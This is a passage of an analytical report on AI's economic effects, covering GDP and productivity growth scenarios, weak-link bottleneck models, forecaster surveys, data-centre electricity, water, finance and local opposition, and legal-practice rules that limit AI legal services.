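| Tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where people use AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
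| TFP, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Annual GDP growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

A study from the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI developer Anthropic, places Acemoglu's estimate and those of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, near its modest scenario, and Goldman's near its substantial one. The study assigns no probabilities to the scenarios, but they are useful because they show how quickly moderate differences multiply. Between the modest and extreme scenarios, no input rises by more than a factor of about four, yet the effect on GDP rises twentyfold.

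In the modest scenario, people use AI in 4 per cent of all tasks and save about 26 per cent of the time on those tasks, nearly the same as Acemoglu's 4.6 and 27 per cent. But the scenario reaches these levels by 2030, several years before his decade ends, and it assumes only that AI's share of the work it can affect doubles from about 10 per cent in mid-2026. Among British executives, hours of AI use grew by half in less than a year. If use keeps growing at anything like that rate, his upper limit of 0.66 per cent will prove too low.

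### New tasks, better models and faster research

Some critics accept Acemoglu's method and dispute his data. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel made different empirical choices and calculated that AI would add 0.7 percentage points a year to TFP growth, about ten times his figure, according to Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*

Others object that the formula measures only savings on work that people already do, so it omits new products and new ways of organising production. Acemoglu agrees that these were important for electricity and the internet. In his framework, reorganising production counts as a kind of new task, so the formula leaves out the change that eventually made electric factories so much more productive. An economist who used it in 1890 would have counted the savings from replacing a steam engine with a motor, but not the gains from moving to a single-storey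 factory.

Acemoglu leaves out new tasks mainly because he thinks the industry isn't trying to create many. In his view, AI companies concentrate on automation and on making money from personal data, when they could be building tools that give electricians, nurses and teachers reliable information. Some new tasks may also raise GDP while making people worse off. In an experiment he cites, students would have paid an average of $53 a month to keep using TikTok or Instagram, but also $19 a month to have everyone they knew, themselves included, leave. On that basis, he suggests that AI could add 2 per cent to GDP through manipulative products and cyberattacks while reducing welfare by 0.72 per cent.

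The formula also treats AI's abilities as more or less fixed. Its estimates of savings come from experiments with much older systems, such as the writing experiment, which used a version of ChatGPT based on GPT-3.5. Since then, agents that can work for hours without help have appeared, and AI has become far better at freelance projects. This is the critics' best-supported point, because it affects both how much work AI can do and how much it saves on each task.

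Acemoglu excluded faster scientific progress because he thought large advances unlikely within ten years. The mathematical results of 2026 make that assumption less safe, though most of them have no practical use yet. Even so, research may add little to growth by 2030. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, AI raises the stock of useful ideas by only 0.6 per cent by then, because experiments still need physical work and discoveries take time to accumulate. They regard this as a lower bound, since their model omits some ways that better research speeds up automation.

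Some of Acemoglu's omissions bias his estimate upward. He makes no allowance for the cost of reorganising firms, although he cites research suggesting that digital technologies can take 20 years to pay off. Small businesses, which do much of the exposed work, had hardly begun to invest in AI when he wrote.

### Weak links

Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, expects AI to become extremely capable but doubts that growth will rise quickly. Conversable Economist (2026), a blog by the managing editor of the journal that published one of his essays, recounts his argument from history. American income per person has grown by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years, and electricity, antibiotics and the internet didn't change that long-run rate. A desktop computer today has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s without making its owner 100 million times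 more productive.

Jones's explanation is that production depends on its weakest links. The space shuttle *Challenger* broke up because of a faulty rubber seal, and improving its other parts would not have saved it. Similarly, in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), he points out that computers invert matrices almost instantly but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

Economists express this with a "constant elasticity of substitution" (CES) formula, in which a number σ measures how easily one kind of task can replace another. If σ is below 1, every task is essential. The formula is simplest when σ is 0.5. With two groups of tasks that produce amounts A and B, total output Y is then given by

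1/Y = a/A + b/B

where a and b are fixed weights. Suppose AI makes A unlimited, so that a/A falls to zero and only b/B remains. If group A originally accounted for a share s of spending, b/B was originally a fraction 1 − s of the total. Output therefore rises by a factor of 1/(1 − s). The same arithmetic limits what a software team can gain from instant code. For other values of σ below 1, unlimited productivity multiplies output by

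(1 − s)^(σ/(σ − 1))

The table applies this to different shares of the economy.

| Share of GDP with unlimited productivity | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (all software) | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| One-third (roughly, all cognitive work) | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| 50% | 1.35 times | 2 times | 8 times |
| 95% | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

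Free and unlimited software would make the country only about 2 per cent richer if σ is 0.5. Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3, and with that value unlimited cognitive work adds less than 20 per cent to GDP.

That last result is too low because the calculation assumes that the people who used to do cognitive work stay idle. If they all moved to the remaining jobs and did them as well as the people already there, labour in those jobs would double. With the same σ and no extra equipment, GDP would then rise by about 48 per cent. The true figure should lie between the two results, since many office workers would at first be less productive than experienced workers in jobs such as electrician. Even 48 per cent is a modest gain from unlimited productivity in a third of the economy.

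The value of σ matters more. At 0.75, the same automation more than triples GDP, and at 1 or more the limit disappears. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5, which comes from an estimate for three broad groups of occupations, and they note that published estimates range from below 1 to above 1. All these estimates are based on ordinary changes in prices and wages, and nobody has seen how firms would behave if most office work cost almost nothing.

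### The case for explosive growth

Forecasters who expect explosive growth reply that AI will automate more than a third of the economy. If they are right, the weak-links formula supports their forecast. With a σ of 0.5, automating 95 per cent of the economy makes it 20 times as large, and automating 99 per cent makes it 100 times as large, so most of the gain comes from the last few tasks.

If machines could do everything, including building more machines, the shortage of workers would no longer limit output. Let each unit of capital produce B units of output a year. If the economy invests a share i of its output and a share δ of its capital wears out each year, the capital stock grows at the rate

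i × B − δ

Jones and Tonetti assume that 20 per cent of output is invested, that capital depreciates by 5 per cent a year, and that each unit of capital initially produces 0.4 units of output a year. Capital then grows by 3 per cent a year. If better technology doubled the output per unit of capital, growth would rise to 11 per cent, and a second doubling would raise it to 27 per cent. Growth keeps speeding up for as long as machines keep improving. In an economy that still needs human workers, by contrast, adding more machines brings diminishing gains.

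Jones and Tonetti simulated how quickly automation might raise economic growth. If automation continues as it has across American business, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless people must always do some of the work. Infinite income is impossible, so the model must stop describing a real economy before then. The fast simulation starts with growth of 4.2 per cent, about twice the actual rate, so the economy is not yet on that path.

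The historical part of their work is less secure than the formula. They asked ChatGPT to estimate which tasks machines had taken over in each decade, a measurement they themselves call "heroic". On those estimates, machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks they do. If automation had spread at half the estimated rate, that minimum would fall to 0.1 percentage points.

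*Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a reply to Jones by the blogger Bayesian Investor, predicts growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, compared with 13 per cent in the fastest case of a more recent draft. The blogger expects automation to happen earlier than Jones is willing to consider.

A few years of very fast growth wouldn't require complete automation. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, AI spreads through office work so quickly that GDP grows by 15 per cent in 2030 without any contribution from robots. That growth ends once there is no office work left to automate. Sustaining it would require machines that can rewire an old building or look after a confused patient at night, and permission to use them. Driverless taxis are the best evidence of how quickly that happens. They can do the whole job, but after ten years of effort they still account for a tiny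 share of driving. AI might shorten the next such effort by speeding up robotics research, but a forecast of 30 per cent growth by 2040 holds only if this happens in nearly every physical occupation at about the same time.

### What economists and AI experts expect

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, collected forecasts between October 2025 and February 2026 from 69 economists, 52 experts from AI companies and policy organisations, 38 forecasters with excellent records and 401 members of the public. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) summarises the results.

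Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found that the median forecast in every group was for American GDP to be growing by 2.5 per cent a year in 2030. Government agencies and private forecasters typically expect 2 per cent over the medium term. The extra half a percentage point would make GDP about 13 per cent larger after 25 years, which is substantial but far from explosive growth.

The respondents expected AI to keep advancing. Economists gave a 47 per cent chance to a "moderate" scenario for 2030, in which AI can run research laboratories with some supervision and finish coding tasks that would take a person five days. They gave 14 per cent to a "rapid" scenario, in which AI can run a company as well as a competent chief executive and robots do nearly all household and industrial tasks faster than people. Even in the rapid scenario, the median economist forecast growth of only 3.5 per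 cent, while the experts as a whole expected about 4 per cent.

They also expected the share of adults in the labour force to fall from about 62 to 55 per cent by 2050 in the rapid scenario. They attributed roughly half of the fall, or about 10 million jobs, to AI. Their reasons for expecting limited growth included the decades that electricity took to raise productivity, an ageing population, and shortages of chips and power.

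Karger and colleagues found that the experts disagreed mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) similarly traces much of the wider dispute to disagreement over whether bottlenecks will hold growth back. Better forecasts of AI's abilities would therefore settle only a small part of the argument.

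The forecast of 3.5 per cent is plausible for 2030, when such machines would be new and few firms would have them. It is much harder to defend for later decades, because if robots could do nearly all industrial work, most of the weak links Jones describes would be gone. The economists were very unsure, and their 80 per cent ranges for growth in 2050 under the rapid scenario ran from 1 to 7 per cent.

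The survey may also be out of date about AI's progress. The five days of coding in its moderate scenario is about 40 working hours. By November 2026 the best public models had a time horizon of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and at the current rate they would reach 40 hours in about two months. They would succeed only half the time on tasks of that length, and the scenario includes much besides coding, but the coding part could arrive three years early.

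Growth forecasts also depend on how researchers ask the question. Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 American adults about AI's future abilities, how much people would use it and how much time it would save, then used their model to calculate the GDP growth that each person's answers implied. The median for 2030 was 5.3 per cent, about twice the public's forecast when the institute asked about growth directly. Either people don't work out what their beliefs about AI imply, or they expect obstacles that the model leaves out.

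### American productivity to the end of 2025

American labour productivity, or output per hour, has grown faster recently than it did in the 2010s. Several of the figures people cite are correct but give quite different impressions.

| Period | Annual growth in output per hour |
|---|---|
| 1947 to 2007 | 2.3% |
| 2007 to 2025 | 1.6% |
| Business cycle that began at the end of 2019 | 2.2% |
| Early 2023 to third quarter of 2025 | 2.7% |
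| Fourth quarter of 2024 to fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.8% |
| Third quarter of 2025 alone, at an annual rate | 5.2% |

The first two rows come from *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine* (2025), by the technology policy institute ITIF, and cover all or most of the economy. The other rows exclude farming. The business-cycle and third-quarter figures come from the official source, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026). Used Car News' *Productivity Jumped in Q4* reports the Bureau's figure for the year to the end of 2025.

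A single productivity figure can mislead. The first estimate of growth in the third quarter of 2025 was 4.9 per cent at an annual rate, but The Productivity Institute's *Q3 2025 US productivity rebounds* points out that productivity was only 1.9 per cent higher than a year earlier. The 2.7 per cent average in Batten's *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell* is higher than an average over the whole cycle because it starts when growth picked up, in early 2023. That was only weeks after ChatGPT's release and before many firms had used it, so something else must have started the acceleration.

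The figure for the whole cycle is the fairest, and it is about 0.6 points above the average since 2007. The model of Korinek and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much of that AI could explain. For mid-2026, they estimate that AI affects 14 per cent of tasks and that people use it for about a tenth of that work, which makes 1.4 per cent of all work. With a gain of 0.30 to 0.45 in logarithms and a labour share of 60 per cent, the total effect on TFP is

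0.014 × 0.30 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25 per cent, or 0.38 per cent with the higher gain.

That is about a tenth of a percentage point a year over the three and a half years since ChatGPT appeared. Korinek and colleagues consider their measure of affected tasks conservative, and extra equipment would also raise output per hour somewhat. But even if the true effect were twice as large, most of the acceleration would have other causes. This fits the executives' reports that AI had so far done very little for their firms' productivity.

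Building AI has affected the economy more than using it. According to the Richmond Fed, a regional branch of the American central bank, AI investment accounted for nearly 92 per cent of GDP growth in the first half of 2025. Such estimates overstate AI's contribution if they don't subtract imports, as the national accounts do. If a company spends $100 on a data centre and $60 of that goes on foreign chips, investment rises by $100 but GDP rises by only $40. AI's net contribution is also smaller because builders and engineers would have found some other work if nobody had wanted data centres.

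Investment of this kind can raise output per hour even if nobody uses AI well, because it gives the economy more equipment per worker. It also counts as output in the year of construction, whether or not the data centre ever earns back its cost. A construction boom is therefore weak evidence of whether Acemoglu or Goldman Sachs is right about the benefits of using AI.

The effect of the business cycle is harder to separate out. Firms tend to keep more staff than they need when sales are weak, then hire few more when demand recovers, so output per hour falls and rises even without a change in technology. In the third quarter of 2025, output grew at an annual rate of 5.4 per cent while hours grew by 0.5 per cent, which could reflect better technology, a recovery of this kind or both. Measuring from the previous peak, as the 2.2 per cent figure does, removes some of the distortion, but the pandemic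 makes this cycle unusual.

### Why two years of data cannot settle a ten-year forecast

The effect Acemoglu predicts is much smaller than the errors in the data. The Bureau of Labor Statistics raised its estimate of growth over the current cycle from 2.0 to 2.2 per cent in a single revision, mainly because it found that people had worked fewer hours than it had estimated. That change of 0.2 points a year is three times the annual effect he expects from AI. Haver Analytics' *Revised Productivity* (2026) warns that quarterly figures swing widely.

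A simple calculation shows how long forecasters might have to wait. Suppose that productivity growth varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, for reasons unrelated to AI. The average over n years then has a standard error of 1/√n. To detect an effect of e points a year with reasonable confidence, the effect should be at least twice that error, so

n ≥ (2/e)²

Goldman's forecast of 1.5 percentage points of extra annual growth would become detectable in national statistics after about two years, and Aghion and Bunel's 0.7 points after about eight. Acemoglu's 0.066 points would take more than 900 years. National statistics could therefore show that his estimate is too low if AI's effect turned out to be large, but they could not confirm an effect as small as the one he predicts within any useful period.

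Even for the larger forecasts, the calculation assumes the same effect every year, which nobody expects. Korinek and colleagues' three scenarios hardly differ before 2028, because all start from the same low level of use. If firms spend heavily on reorganisation first, measured productivity may even dip before it rises. The lack of a clear AI effect by 2025 is therefore weak evidence against the substantial scenario, and the recent 2.8 per cent figure is equally weak evidence for it.

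The inputs to Acemoglu's estimate are easier to check than the total. If people use AI for well over 5 per cent of all work by 2028 and still save at least a quarter of their time on that work, his upper limit will have proved too low several years before the forecast period ends, even if the national figures are too noisy to show it.

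## Data centres: electricity, finance and local opposition

Forecasts of fast growth assume that people will use AI far more than they do now. That would take many more data centres, the large buildings that house the computers, and a great deal of electricity. If companies can't build and power the data centres in time, deployment could stall however good the models become.

### From the chip to the power station

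Running an AI model depends on a chain of equipment, and the scarcest part limits the whole chain. Extra chips, for example, are useless in a building without power. Specialised chips do the calculations. They need fast memory beside them, and a factory joins the two in a step called advanced packaging. The finished servers go into a building with its own cooling. The building takes power from the grid through transformers, and the grid needs lines and power stations with spare capacity.

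The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, studied these shortages in spring 2026 and summarised its findings in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. The IEA's estimates of the delays vary widely.

| Link | How long it takes to get more |
|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | About two years to bring a new factory into operation; shortage likely until at least the end of 2027 |
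| Transformers | Two to three years |
| Gas turbines | About five years |
| Grid connection | Five to ten years in many places |

Data centres are being built faster than the grid can connect them. Satellite tracking shows that the capacity of those designed for AI more than tripled in 18 months. Connections take longest where data centres already cluster. In northern Virginia, which has more of them than anywhere else, getting a connection can take a decade, according to BusinessGhana's *Data centers now attract more investment than finding new oil supplies*.

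Electricity is a small part of the cost of an AI data centre. An advanced one costs $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt of capacity, including its servers. The midpoint of that range, spread over five years, is $9,000 a year. Electricity for a kilowatt used all year, at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, adds about $700. Doubling the electricity price would raise the total cost by about 7 per cent, so a developer can easily outbid most other customers for a supply that arrives a year sooner.

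Some developers are therefore building their own gas-fired power stations. *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026), a set of IEA slides, puts these projects in the United States at 47 gigawatts (one gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor). Only about a fifth had begun clearing land or building. A data centre that generates its own power needs 30 to 70 per cent more generating capacity than it uses, to cover breakdowns and sudden swings in demand. Like other buyers, the developers are also waiting for scarce turbines. The IEA expects on-site gas plants to supply 15 to 27 gigawatts by 2030, which would help considerably but not replace the grid.

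### Training a model and serving its users

A shortage of computing power can slow the training of new models or the use of existing ones. Training is hard to spread across many small sites because it requires thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, but a developer can run copies of a finished model wherever data centres have spare capacity.

One training run takes less electricity than its reputation suggests. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. If a data centre performs 3 × 10¹¹ useful operations per joule, a reasonable figure for recent chips, such a run needs

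10²⁶ / (3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3.3 × 10¹⁴ joules, or about 0.09 terawatt-hours (TWh).

The world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (485 billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2025. The training run would need a steady supply of about 43 megawatts for three months, while half of the data centres now being planned are designed for at least 200 megawatts. Developers also run many experiments before the final training run, and these can easily use more computing power than the run does. A shortage would mean fewer experiments and a later or weaker next model.

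Running AI models now uses more electricity than training them. Short text answers account for very little of this. The IEA estimates that if AI answered every conventional internet search in the world with simple text, it would use less than 4 TWh a year. Agents, video and step-by-step reasoning can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request as simple text. The IEA estimates that a moderately complex agent task uses 50 watt-hours. Ten billion such tasks a day would use about 180 TWh a year, more than a third of what all data centres used in 2025.

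When there is too little capacity to serve everyone, developers raise prices, limit how much each customer can use or steer people towards smaller models. That slows deployment most in work that needs agents running for hours, and least in work that needs a paragraph of text.

### A projection that hardly moved

In November 2026 the IEA projected in its annual *World Energy Outlook* that data centres would use about 1,000 TWh in 2030. The projection comes from the agency's Stated Policies Scenario, which is based on policies that governments have already set out, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports that AI accounts for about three-quarters of the increase, and lists slow grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power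 equipment as the main limits on growth.

The agency's earlier projections were similar. The first figure here comes from PV Tech's *AI data centre demand to ‘more than double’ by 2030*.

| Date of IEA projection | Electricity use in 2030 | Annual growth implied |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 945 TWh | 15% from 2024 |
| Spring 2026 | 950 TWh | 14% from 2025 |
| November 2026 | about 1,000 TWh | 16% from 2025 |

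The increase of about 6 per cent over 19 months may partly reflect a change of scenario. Meanwhile, demand for AI grew sharply. Five technology companies raised their capital spending to more than $400 billion in 2025, mostly for data centres, and planned a further 75 per cent increase in 2026. Kauf explains that the central projection changed little because shortages held back construction. The agency therefore seems to have underestimated both the demand and the shortages, and the two errors nearly cancelled out. Its highest-growth case from 2025, in which consumption tripled by 2030, now looks less likely even though demand for the electricity has risen.

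Other forecasters expect faster growth. IANS's *Data center electricity demand to grow nearly 26 pc globally in 2026* (2026) cites an estimate of 447 TWh for 2025 and 565 TWh for 2026. At that growth rate, consumption would exceed 1,400 TWh by 2030. The two estimates for 2025 differ by 38 TWh, more than half of a year's growth, because companies disclose little about their electricity use.

The world as a whole has enough electricity. Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030* puts global consumption at 28,200 TWh in 2025 and projects 33,600 TWh in 2030, with data centres' share rising from 1.7 to 3 per cent. But data centres already take 20 to 30 per cent of the electricity in some states and cities. Eastmoney's *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负* (2026) reports that fewer than 100 large AI projects would together need 50 gigawatts, roughly Britain's peak demand.

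However, lists of planned projects are a poor basis for a forecast, because many of the projects will never get built. In Texas, requests to connect large users, mostly data centres, grew from 63 gigawatts in December 2024 to over 230 in January 2026, more than two and a half times the state's record demand of 85.

### Emissions and water

The IEA expects data centres' emissions to rise more slowly than their electricity use, according to *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (Kitson, 2026). If electricity use doubles while emissions rise by 70 per cent, average emissions per kilowatt-hour fall by 15 per cent. In 2030, the IEA expects natural gas to supply around 60 per cent of data centres' electricity in the United States, and coal to supply nearly half of the electricity for AI data centres in China. In the European Union, it expects renewable sources to supply about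 70 per cent of data centres' electricity.

In its spring projection, the agency expects data centres' emissions to reach about 350 million tonnes in 2035, around 2 per cent of emissions from the world's electricity sector. These emissions matter when governments are trying to cut their totals, but they are too small for climate policy alone to stop construction, because a government seeking quick cuts in electricity emissions could find much larger ones elsewhere.

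Water is similar in that the global total is small and the local effect can be large. Many data centres cool their servers by evaporating water. Evaporating a litre removes about 0.68 kilowatt-hours of heat, so a site that used no other method would need about 1.5 litres for each kilowatt-hour. For all the world's data centres in 2025, that gives

485 billion kWh × 1.5 litres ≈ 730 billion litres.

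People withdraw about 4,000 cubic kilometres of fresh water a year, so this rough upper estimate is about 0.02 per cent of the total. It excludes the water that power stations use. For a 100-megawatt data centre, the same calculation gives 3.6 million litres a day, as much as 24,000 people would use at home at 150 litres each. That is a serious demand in a small town with a dry summer. Operators can recirculate the water in closed pipes and cool it with chillers, but chillers use more electricity, which is another local complaint.

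### Votes against data centres

On 3 November 2026, Americans in 10 states voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centres, by CNBC's count. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026) lists the opponents' main concerns as electricity bills, water and air pollution. Losses in so many places suggest that the opposition doesn't depend on one badly handled project.

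The complaint that data centres raise other customers' bills is sometimes right. If a data centre opens late or uses less power than its owner asked for, other customers may have to pay for new power lines and generators that aren't fully used. But if the grid has spare capacity, a data centre's demand can lower the price per unit by spreading fixed costs over more sales. Kauf compares changes in demand and prices between 2019 and 2024 across American states, Europe and Asia, and finds that growing demand didn't necessarily go with higher prices. Regulators can also make data centres pay for the lines they need.

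In the second quarter of 2025 alone, local opponents blocked or delayed 20 American data centre projects worth an estimated $98 billion. Data centres still used 17 per cent more electricity worldwide that year, because companies had other sites. At least 37 American states were offering tax incentives in late 2025, so a company that loses a vote in one county can often find another that will accept its project.

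Restrictions elsewhere have protected particular grids but pushed some construction to other places. Singapore paused new data centres in 2019 and later reopened applications for limited capacity, while neighbouring Malaysia became a main centre of growth in the region. Dublin's grid operator stopped accepting new connection requests until 2028. In Canada, Alberta set a temporary cap of 1.2 gigawatts after companies asked to connect 16 gigawatts, more than the province's peak demand.

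Developers who move may still face opposition, though. Kauf shows that 19 of the 21 big AI sites under construction in the United States are within 65 kilometres of a city of at least 100,000 people. Developers evidently want a city's power lines, fibre-optic cables and workers, so they keep choosing places with many potential opponents. A developer who moves also has to join another queue for a grid connection. Local votes therefore probably delay individual projects by months or years without stopping the industry's growth. Statewide bans would be much harder to avoid, and a run of 40 defeats may encourage politicians to propose them.

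### Borrowed money

In the IEA's central projection, data centres need about $3.9 trillion of investment between 2026 and 2030. The largest technology companies used to pay for construction out of the cash their businesses earned. In 2026 construction will absorb nearly all of that cash, so they are also borrowing.

The Bank of England warned in late November 2026 that this borrowing was adding to risks in the global financial system. According to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026), the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year. The Bank called the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a chip maker invests in an AI company that then spends the money on the investor's chips. This makes both companies look healthier than if the customer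 had paid from its own earnings, and trouble at one quickly spreads to the other. The Bank also thought share prices still looked "stretched" on some measures despite recent falls, and depended on AI delivering the profits investors expected.

AI companies can't keep increasing their spending at the current rate for long. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. Its spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If Anthropic's growth continued, its spending would rise from about $40 billion a year to about $640 billion in two years, close to what five of the largest technology companies together planned to invest in 2026. To pay for that, Anthropic would need its revenue to grow almost as fast, or investors to keep covering a widening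 gap.

If they refused, deployment would slow in stages. Lenders would first demand higher interest, and developers would cancel data centres they hadn't started. Sites already under construction would mostly still open, so the shortage of capacity would appear a year or two later. AI companies that had been selling access below cost would have to raise prices, and they would train fewer large models. The American economy would lose some of the investment that has recently supported its growth.

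A fall in share prices doesn't necessarily set this off. Shares in newer companies that rent out computing power more than doubled between March and October 2025, then lost nearly all of the gain by February 2026. The largest companies still raised their investment plans for 2026. They could do so because they have other profitable businesses, which many of the newer companies lack.

Most existing AI services would survive a crash. A data centre costs $45,000 per kilowatt up front but only about $700 per kilowatt a year in electricity, so the owner would save little by switching it off. If the owner went bankrupt, a buyer could pick up the site cheaply and charge less for its use. Something similar happened after the telecoms crash of 2001, when later internet companies used fibre-optic cable that failed firms had laid. Fibre lasts for decades, but AI chips go out of date within several years,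 so a long investment slump would eventually reduce capacity. A crash would be more likely to delay new capabilities than remove existing ones.

### When falling costs are enough

The strongest objection to treating energy or money as a firm limit is that AI needs less of both each year to achieve the same result. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year, faster than the price of computing power, batteries or DNA sequencing ever fell. They based this on the cheapest model that could reach each score at different dates, using five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill.

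In one example, OpenAI's o3 model cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to score 75 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) puts the cost of roughly the same score in mid-2026 at $0.0004 a question, about 725 times less. That is an 80-fold fall per year, far faster than the average.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower estimate, a five- to tenfold decline a year, and cites earlier work in which the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.23-fold on another. A newer model can also match an older one on a test but be worse at messy office work, and then the price of equally useful help has fallen less than the price of an equal score. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) notes that the 13-fold figure isn't an average of what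 people pay. Customers tend to buy better models and give them longer jobs. OpenAI's researchers, for example, quadrupled their daily use of agents, measured at customer prices, within two months.

Whether electricity becomes the limit depends on a race between efficiency and use. Let w be the factor by which the amount of AI work grows each year, counting a long agent task as many short answers. Let e be the factor by which the work done per kilowatt-hour grows. Electricity use then grows by a factor of

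w / e

The IEA finds that energy per task has been falling at least tenfold a year, while AI-focused data centres used 50 per cent more electricity in 2025. These figures imply that AI work grew about 15-fold. In spring, the agency projected that these data centres would triple their consumption, from about 155 TWh in 2025 to 465 TWh in 2030. The table uses 465 TWh as the available supply in 2030 and compares it with what users would want at different rates.

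| Yearly growth in AI work (w) | Yearly gain in efficiency (e) | Electricity wanted in 2030 | Is 465 TWh enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 10-fold | 155 TWh | Yes |
| 12-fold | 10-fold | 386 TWh | Yes |
| 15-fold | 13-fold | 317 TWh | Yes |
| 15-fold | 10-fold | 1,177 TWh | No, demand passes it in 2028 |
| 10-fold | 5-fold | 4,960 TWh | No, demand passes it in 2027 |

If AI work grows 15-fold a year, growth in electricity use depends on whether efficiency improves 10-fold or 13-fold, and published estimates of falling prices differ by more than that. Prices also include chips and profit, so they are only a rough guide to energy. Faster efficiency gains could also speed up growth in use, because people find more uses for AI when it gets cheaper, as doctors did with scans when reading them became cheaper. None of these rates is likely to hold for five years, which is another reason to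 treat confident forecasts of AI's electricity use with caution.

Electricity use can't reach the amounts in the last two rows. Prices would rise until demand matched supply, and people would drop the least valuable uses first. A company would stop generating unwatched videos long before it gave up an agent that repairs its software. The same supply would still support more work each year as long as efficiency improved.

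Part of that improvement would continue even if nobody built another data centre. Leading AI chips do roughly 30 to 40 per cent more work per watt each year, so software and better models must account for the remaining factor of about seven in a tenfold yearly gain. Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in models' capabilities. He also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to test new methods. He works for a company that buys a great deal of computing power, but experiments do use chips, so a long shortage would eventually slow the gains in efficiency too.

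Electricity is far from limiting most employers' use of AI. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an upper-end estimate that nearly two billion AI agents could soon be running at once if they used cheap models. The executives surveyed in four countries used AI for an hour and a half a week. If that rose to seven hours by 2030, the increase would be less than fivefold, and a single year of efficiency gains at the recent rate would offset it, provided the work stayed about as demanding. Shortages of power and chips will first affect the companies that train models and the customers who keep agents running all day.

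## Legal services and schools: limits set by rules

A chatbot can draft a will or finish a pupil's homework for almost nothing, on a phone the user already owns, so electricity and cost do little to slow AI in law and education. Rules slow it more, but they restrict organisations much more tightly than individuals.

### Who may give legal advice

American states forbid the unauthorised practice of law, which broadly means applying legal knowledge to a person's circumstances without a licence. In some states it is a felony. A general guide to court procedure is legal, but advising someone on what to write in their court papers may not be. Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) explain in *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, a Lawfare essay, that it is unclear how these laws apply to chatbots. Some scholars think an AI system can't break them because it isn't a person. New York's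 bar association has warned that chatbots "now hover on the line".

The uncertainty can be expensive for anyone who offers such a service. LegalZoom, which automates routine legal documents, has been sued over unauthorised practice of law in Missouri, California and New Jersey. North Carolina's bar obtained a court judgment that set conditions on LegalZoom's business in the state.

The rules probably do the most harm in debt cases. American debt collectors filed about 4 million lawsuits in 2013, up from 1.7 million in 1993. More than 70 per cent of defendants lose because they never respond, though many of the claims have no merit. New York has a tick-box form for responding, but it asks, for example, whether the defendant wants to invoke "laches" (that the other side waited too long to sue). Upsolve, a nonprofit, trained volunteers to help people with the form and asked a federal court to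 protect them from prosecution. A judge granted the order, but Curl and colleagues report that an appeals court threw it out because the judge had applied the wrong free-speech test. An AI tool could explain the form to every defendant in the state, but whoever offered it would run a similar legal risk.

Most states also limit who may share in legal fees, which keeps outside investors out of law firms. In a 2017 survey, lawyers were paid for only 1.6 hours of an eight-hour day, because finding clients, paperwork and chasing payments took up much of the rest. At the average price of $260 an hour, that is $416 a day, or $52 for each hour worked. AI could do some of the paperwork without any change in the law. If that doubled the paid hours, a lawyer could halve the hourly price and earn the same, provided there were enough clients.

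Some states have relaxed their rules. Arizona dropped its limits on ownership and fee-sharing, and the number of businesses authorised under the new rules grew from 19 in 2022 to 136 in 2025. Utah let businesses apply for exemptions, but its supreme court later made them harder to get, and the number of authorised businesses fell from 39 to 11 over the same period. Seven states have created a new class of legal adviser below a full lawyer, and ten more are considering doing so. These changes apply to businesses and advisers whether or not they use AI.

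### When both sides have AI

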